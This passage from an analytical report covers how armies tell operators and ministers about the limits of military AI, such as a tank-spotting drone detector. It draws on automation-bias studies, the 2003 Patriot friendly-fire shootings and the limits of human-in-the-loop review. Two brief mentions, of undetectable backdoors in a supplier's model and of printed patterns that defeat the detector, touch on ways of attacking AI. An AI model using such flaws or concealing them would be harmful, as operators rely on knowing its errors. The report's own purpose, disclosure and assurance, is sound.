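| **How certain we are** | In the same conditions, the true figures could be 5 to 18 missed tanks in 100, and 0 to 7 false flags in 100 other vehicles. |
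| **Not tested** | Snow, rain, fog, smoke, dusk, night, towns, heights above 400 metres, nets, decoys, painted patterns, ambulances. We have no error rates for these. |
| **Warning signs** | The ground does not look like grass or farmland. A flag flickers on and off the same vehicle. You can see a tank that has no flag. The lens is dirty or wet. The drone raises more than 20 flags in a day on a road with no reported tanks. |
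| **What to do then** | Search the pictures yourself. Get a second source before you report a vehicle as a tank. Write "detector outside tested conditions" in your report. Save the pictures and tell the maintenance team. |
| **Expiry** | 30 September, or earlier if anyone changes the model, camera or processor. |
| **Approved by** | Name and telephone number of the risk owner. |

The page gives errors as counts so that the reader can see how much evidence there is. The sample of 40 tanks beside trees is small, but the eight misses among them are probably not due to chance. If trees made no difference, at least eight of the ten misses would fall among those 40 tanks less than 1% of the time. The two falsely flagged tractors are much weaker evidence. The page reports them because an operator may recognise the pattern, but two mistakes cannot show that the system won't falsely flag lorries too.

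Untested conditions have their own row because an unknown error rate is different from a high one. The detector might work well in light rain, so an operator who reads "poor in rain" may ignore a correct flag, while one who reads nothing about rain may assume that the summer figures apply. *The UK's AI Principles* asks project teams to consider the harm from not using a capability as well as the harm from misuse. A page that contained only warnings might lead operators to switch off the detector in conditions where it performed well.

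The limit of 20 flags a day is twice the average number of false flags a drone raises daily. If the errors are independent, a drone will exceed the limit on only about one day in 700. Fifty drones would then trigger about two needless investigations a month, which a maintenance team could manage.

This limit is less effective at detecting moderate changes. If the false-flag rate doubled to 4%, the drone would exceed the limit on about 44% of days, so the team would typically notice after two or three days. A lower limit would give an earlier warning but cause more needless investigations. JSP 936 requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate", and a project can use a calculation like this to justify the rate it chooses. Counting flags does not reliably detect a rise in missed tanks, so somebody also has to search a sample of the pictures without flags.

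The expiry date causes a practical difficulty, because a new model needs new counts. CSIS cites the European Defence Agency's finding that defence systems need updates faster than a full approval process allows, and proposes a quicker route for routine changes, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating domain. That is reasonable if the quicker route still includes a test on held-back pictures. CSIS also recommends that contracts name who will decide on retraining and which events, such as operators' incident reports, will prompt that decision.

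### What "95% accurate" leaves out

A supplier might round the detector's 94% up and label it "95% accurate". On a test of 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, that figure means 10 errors, but those errors can be of different kinds. A detector that misses 10 tanks and raises no false flags is 95% accurate, and so is one that finds every tank but flags 10 other vehicles.

On a road with 100 tanks and 9,900 other vehicles, the test rates imply that A would find 90 tanks and raise no false flags. B would find all 100 tanks but also flag 990 other vehicles, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. The accuracy figure would not help an army choose between them. The army might want B to search for tanks that threaten a convoy, and A when it will send a crew on a dangerous journey for each flag.

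A single percentage also gives the operator no information about trees, snow or the height of the drone, or about what to do. An operator who sees a flag flicker at dusk cannot tell from "95%" whether to trust it. The one-page statement states that nobody has tested the system at dusk, that flickering is a warning sign and that the operator should search the picture. Whether operators act on such a page needs separate evidence.

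### Telling operators without telling the enemy

If a statement of limits says that a system can miss tanks parked beside trees, an enemy who obtains it will learn to park tanks there. This is a serious objection to including such details, because they help an opponent as well as an operator. But an operator who is not told about the weakness will not search beside trees.

Suppose there are 100 tanks, 60 in the open and 40 beside trees, and the detector misses them at the same rates as in the test. Operators who know about the weakness search the trees themselves and find half of the tanks that the detector missed there. An enemy who learns of the weakness moves every tank beside trees. The table shows how many tanks nobody finds.

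| | Enemy does not know | Enemy knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Operators do not know** | 10 | 20 |
| **Operators know** | 6 | 10 |

In this example, telling the operators does no harm even if the information is certain to leak, because 10 tanks escape either way. If the enemy may discover the weakness without a leak, perhaps by noticing which tanks survive, telling the operators is clearly better.

The result depends on how much the operators can do with the information. If they found only a quarter of the missed tanks, 8 would escape without a leak and 15 with one. Telling the operators would then reduce the expected number of escaped tanks only if the chance of a leak was below two in seven, assuming the enemy had no other way to learn about the trees. A risk owner therefore needs to ask, for each weakness, how far operators can make up for it and how likely the enemy is to discover it without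 a leak.

Some weaknesses need different wording for different readers. A picture of a printed pattern that defeats the detector would give the enemy the design, and few operators would see the pattern in the field. The operator's page can instead read "report any tank the detector has not flagged", which helps against the pattern without revealing it. The full description can go to the risk owner and the engineers working on a repair.

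Under JSP 936, people who explain a system must take security into account, and where they have good reason to withhold details, they should find another way to give users sufficient understanding. A model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. Where the details of its errors are equally sensitive, operators without clearance, including allied operators, will need a separate version of the statement of limits. The risk owner should record what that version omits and why, because secrecy can also hide a weakness that is merely embarrassing.

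### When the supplier has the information

The army can write most of the operator's page without the supplier's help. It can run the detector on its own pictures, count the errors and record the conditions. But those tests may not reveal whether the supplier trained the model on some of the same pictures, which would inflate the score. They are also unlikely to expose a backdoor and cannot show which other company's model the product contains. When the detector fails, engineers who cannot see the training data may not be able to tell whether more pictures would fix the fault.

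JSP 936 requires the same confidence in a purchased system as in one that the ministry built. Projects must document the origin of all training and test data, including data from third parties, and suppliers must justify their confidence in components from elsewhere. But JSP 936 says only that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models. A project can therefore be required to provide evidence that it has no contractual right to obtain.

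CSIS overstates the clause in JSP 936 when it describes it as giving a right of access to model weights (the parameters), training data and evaluation code. Its practical point still holds, because access depends on the supplier's cooperation. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard contract conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents, and were not written with training data or model weights in mind. In the 2025 senior officers' report, the ministry also noted a pressing need for more consistent contract terms.

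Suppliers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about disclosure. CSIS notes that small companies may depend on their intellectual property to survive, and a full description of the training data could help a competitor copy the product. One solution is to let an independent assessor inspect the material and report only the findings that affect risk. CSIS also proposes escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the data and model in case the supplier fails or refuses access. Escrow would help the army maintain the detector later, but it would help the army learn about the detector's errors only if someone is allowed to examine the material before a crisis.

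Large foreign suppliers are harder to bind. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) says that British evaluators' access to the leading American models relies on trust and goodwill. In its June 2026 letter, the UK Ministry of Defence said it would explore ways to evaluate any model, from any supplier, for any task. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot platform on which suppliers can demonstrate their models on defence tasks. Such tests can count a model's errors even when the supplier keeps its design secret, though CSIS notes that the ministry has not yet defined how it will use the results in monitoring after purchase.

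The statement should list any missing information. For the tank detector, the risk owner's version might read: "The supplier has not said whether the test vehicles appeared in the training data. The true error rate may be higher." The risk owner could then order a test on vehicles the supplier has never seen, limit the detector to tasks where people review every picture, or refuse to use it. JSP 936 requires refusal when problems with the assurance itself create too much risk.

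## How operators respond to stated limits

A written warning helps only if the operator acts on it in the right cases. Suppose an operator working alone is right in 80% of cases. Suppose also that the system is right in 90% of cases inside its ODD and 40% outside it, and that a fifth of cases fall outside. An operator who always follows the system is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%, of cases, no better than working alone. An operator who follows the system inside the ODD and ignores it outside is right in 88% of cases. If the operator notices only half of the outside cases, the figure is 84%.

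Needless distrust can cancel the gain. Let *h* be the share of outside cases in which the operator sets the system aside, and *f* the share of inside cases in which they do the same. Then

accuracy = 80% + 8(h − f) percentage points.

If an alarming briefing leads an operator to override the system half the time regardless of where the case falls, *h* and *f* are both 0.5 and accuracy returns to 80%. To improve accuracy, a statement of limits therefore has to raise *h* by more than it raises *f*.

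The gain also depends on how well the operator performs in the conditions where the system does poorly, such as snow, which hides tanks from people too. If the operator's 80% is an average of 85% inside the ODD and 60% outside it, always relying on the system inside and the operator outside gives 84% overall instead of 88%.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong, keeps *h* low. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better, raises *f*.

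Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Each person judged ten aircraft as friendly or hostile and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser described as an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could change theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

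People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge made people overconfident. But these rates combine right and wrong advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. The figure for the most knowledgeable also comes from few people, since only 25 respondents answered both test questions about AI correctly.

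Every adviser came with a very short statement of limits, either that it had undergone extensive testing and training for these conditions or that both were still under way. For AI advisers, the more favourable statement raised the rate of changed answers by only about 1.7 percentage points.

Future officers paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was not. In the comparison group, the two rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

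Cadets were also less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from an AI. On the easier aircraft, which people could check by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, against 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, age and sex. Military training may explain the difference, but it was not assigned at random, and the two surveys were three years apart.

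The same study reports nearly equal algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. It counts aversion in every round in which the advice was right and the person did not switch. The rates therefore seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so they may overstate how often people neglected good advice. The study analysed 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected without excluding correct first answers, given 702 people, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

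Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when many civilians might be harmed. The researchers found no automation bias. More detailed information closed the gap between the two sources, which shows that participants accepted the system more but does not establish that the extra approvals were right.

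These results conflict less than they seem to. Identifying an aircraft on a screen in seven seconds is a different decision from approving a strike that may kill civilians, and people may well be too trusting in the first and wary in the second. Shereshevsky calls for research on the conditions that lead to each response.

The West Point data do not cover errors of omission, a kind of automation bias in which the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alert, as when the tank detector misses a tank and the pilot flies on. The aircraft experiment could measure only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving a detector may therefore make its remaining errors harder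 for the operator to catch.

### Ways of wording the same limit

On the road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, about 31% of the vehicles the detector flags are tanks. An army could tell operators this in at least six ways.

| Form | What the operator gets |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "This flag has a 31% chance of being right." |
| Counts | "Of 10,000 vehicles here, 100 are tanks. The detector flags 90 of them and 198 others." |
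| Verbal scale | "This vehicle is unlikely to be a tank." |
| Confidence display | A bar beside the flag, about a third full |
| Explanation | The flagged picture, with the part that most influenced the score marked |
| Training on failures | Twenty flags from this road to check, of which about 14 turn out to be wrong |

Giving figures as counts rather than percentages is the best-supported way to improve understanding. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled experiments in which people had to work out probabilities, such as how likely a disease is after a positive test. About 4% answered correctly when given percentages and about 24% when given counts. Because three-quarters still failed with counts, a statement of limits should give the operator the finished answer as well as the counts.

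Verbal scales are standard in intelligence work. The British Probability Yardstick defines "unlikely" as roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" as 40% to just under 50%, "likely" as 55% to 75%, "highly likely" as 80% to 90% and "almost certain" as 95% or more. The American scale, as reproduced by the National Academies, uses 20% to 45% for "unlikely". A 43% chance is therefore "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one. In a 2014 study of readers in 24 countries, David Budescu and others showed that people interpret such phrases closer to their official meaning when the numbers appear beside them. Like the research on counts, the study measured understanding and did not test decisions in the field.

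A confidence display can change how much people trust a model without improving their decisions. In an experiment published in 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing a model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not. The decisions people made with the model's help did not become more accurate, perhaps because people had too little information that the model lacked. The display is also only as reliable as the model's calibration. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote in 2025 that it remained unclear how analysts use the uncertainty that large models report, or how it affects analysts' reliance on the models.

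DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* reports that, for images, audio and sensor data, users preferred explanation by example, in which the software shows similar cases from its training. But people can prefer an explanation that misleads them. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and others found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so *h* fell along with *f*. Kahn and colleagues cite a later review with a similar warning about explanations that are too simple or too demanding, especially for people with little background in AI. According to that review, designs that make users check the advice themselves work best.

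Experiencing a system's failures does seem to change how operators behave. In an experiment that Elin Bahner and others published in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had encountered rare failures of the adviser in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. The sample was small and the setting was not military, but armies also want operators to check a system's advice. JSP 936 already requires training, which could easily include a set of real misses and false alarms.

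*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of trust in AI, in which officers at two American war colleges rated hypothetical systems for strategic decisions. They trusted a system more if it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left some control to people and came under international oversight. An army could use these findings to get officers to accept a system, but the findings do not show whether officers would know when to reject its advice.

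### Intelligence for ministers

Senior officials seldom see the systems whose output they rely on. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to tell them about those systems' limits. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) carried out the study at the request of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly intelligence analysts and officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictitious threat to an election, using reports based on the output of an invented classifier.

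The officials scrutinised the AI-based reports much more closely than other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to establish causes, and wanted corroboration from other sources before taking any serious action. A few asked how the model had been trained and evaluated. Others could not follow the answers, and the technically minded led the discussion. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

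Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting assessments in layers, with a main assessment that anyone can read, technical detail on request, and short expert briefings before important meetings. Analysts would summarise a model's many measurements as two, its accuracy and its past consistency, then combine these into one confidence rating that feeds into the Probability Yardstick.

That reduction is convenient for a minister, but it can hide the most important boundary, the edge of the ODD. The system in the opening example is right 80% of the time overall, which is "highly likely" on the yardstick. That phrase is also correct inside the ODD, but outside it the chance is 40%, a "realistic possibility". The analyst has to establish whether the case falls inside the ODD before choosing the phrase, because the reader of the finished report can no longer tell.

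The exercise is good evidence of what officials ask for. It does not show which presentation leads to better decisions, because Hughes and colleagues set out to learn what gave officials confidence. They also warn that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and they left tactical decisions out of the study.

Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key British judgements before the invasion of Iraq did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. The government responded by creating the office that now sets standards for intelligence assessment.

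### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the same war, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software had misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot followed rules that engineers had written rather than learning from examples, but its crews, like users of a learned classifier, had to judge whether a label on a screen was right.

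People in the programme already knew about the weakness. Hawley's US Army Research Laboratory study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), reports that the software had misclassified aircraft and missiles in a series of operational tests. Later software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the findings did not reach crew training, tactics or operating procedures. Hawley writes that users either were not told or were told and did little about it.

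A second familiar weakness was the equipment that aircraft carry to answer electronic challenges, so that air defences can identify them as friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that this equipment performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board said it was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting repair.

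According to the Defense Science Board, however, crews learned to trust the software, which ran largely automatically. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". He also describes training that the Army's own board of inquiry criticised as rote drill. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

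There were reasons for this trust. A crew has little time to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile, and Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. None of them caused damage, and the board judged the missile defence a substantial success. A crew told only that the software makes mistakes might have hesitated to fire at a real missile.

The crews lacked a sense of how rare real missiles would be. The design suited heavy missile attacks, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the period in which the nine missiles arrived. The two wrongful engagements amounted to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nobody could have given crews either figure before the war. But the tests had shown that the error was possible, and planners knew that the sky would be full of friendly aircraft, so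 a briefing could have warned crews that some apparent missiles would be aircraft and told them what to check first.

Hawley cautions against blaming the operators too much, as they largely did what the Army had trained them to do. The official remedies were to give operators more control, with new software and displays to support it, and to train them on confusing scenarios with surprises they have not been briefed on.

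### Whether a human in the loop makes up for the limits

After Patriot, officials wanted people to have more say, and many armed forces now respond to worries about AI in the same way. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), written for NATO commanders, lists automation bias among the risks of AI and human-in-the-loop oversight among the safeguards. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE argues that human participation improves decisions, makes them more legitimate, keeps somebody accountable and, in some people's view, respects human dignity.

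As a claim about errors, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person reviews the system's output before anyone acts on it.
2. That person has the time, information and skill to recognise a wrong output.
3. That person has the authority to refuse it, and will use it.
4. The person will therefore catch the errors that the system makes beyond its limits.

The conclusion holds only when the operator has time, information, skill and authority. If each is present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four are present in only about 66%.

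The most obvious pressure is on time. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a traditional process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. One officer on an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each of the 50, compared with more than three days per target under the older process. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that human judgement then becomes a procedure. Supporters reply that the machine does the tedious searching and leaves people free to think. That is possible if the army keeps the people. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven Smart System needed only 20 staff to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000, but those 20 cannot check everything the 2,000 handled.

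Kahn and colleagues think that the outcomes of Israel's use of Lavender, a system that produced targets for officers to review, reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They think early press reports that the officers had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong. If they are right, the decisive human judgement was the choice of confidence threshold, which was made before any target appeared.

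A reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system. Two people who look at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from LASR, a British partnership on AI security, points out that reviewers cannot catch problems they cannot see, and that an AI-written explanation may hide the flaw it should reveal. An independent source, such as a second sensor or a patrol on the ground, is the best safeguard, but it is often unavailable when the decision is urgent.

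The European Defence Agency uses the example of a fictional pilot whose drone can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the link, but cannot tell friend from foe. Her video is poor, there is dust around the target, and she has no estimate of how likely the drone is to hit. Once the link fails, she cannot see what the drone is doing or call it off. The agency calls for a "human-before-the-loop" approach, in which people settle the rules and the recovery actions in advance.

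Because the system usually works, operators get little practice and their skill can fade. If this lowered an operator's accuracy outside the ODD from 80% to 40%, even perfect switching between system and operator at the boundary would gain nothing, because the operator would be no more accurate there than the machine. The West Point results suggest that military education may help, and regular practice without the system would maintain the skill, but both take up time that a faster system was meant to save.

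Formal authority to refuse a recommendation is easier to grant than to use if commanders reward speed, or if standing procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a risk that Kahn and colleagues raise. The Israeli experiments are evidence against the idea that soldiers simply obey machines. But a participant in an experiment risks nothing by refusing a recommendation, whereas a Patriot officer who holds fire may be responsible for a missile that gets through.

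The argument therefore holds for some tasks and fails for others. An analyst who is sorting yesterday's pictures, has a second source and can ask a colleague may catch most of a detector's false flags, but a pilot who has lost the link will catch none. *Trust in AI*, a paper by Balis and O'Neill for the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate as AI spreads through command work. LASR still regards the human in the loop as a necessary safeguard for now, mainly because somebody must be accountable. Accountability is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but making someone accountable does not make them better at spotting a misidentified vehicle.

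An army can measure how well its crews apply a stated limit by mixing cases from inside and outside the ODD in an exercise and recording when crews override the system. If they override it in 60 of 100 outside cases and 15 of 100 inside cases, h − f is 0.45, and accuracy in the opening example rises from 80% to 83.6%. Repeating the exercise with crews randomly assigned to different wordings of the limit would show which wording works better. Crews may be unusually alert when they know trainers are watching, so the measured gain is probably larger than the gain in service.
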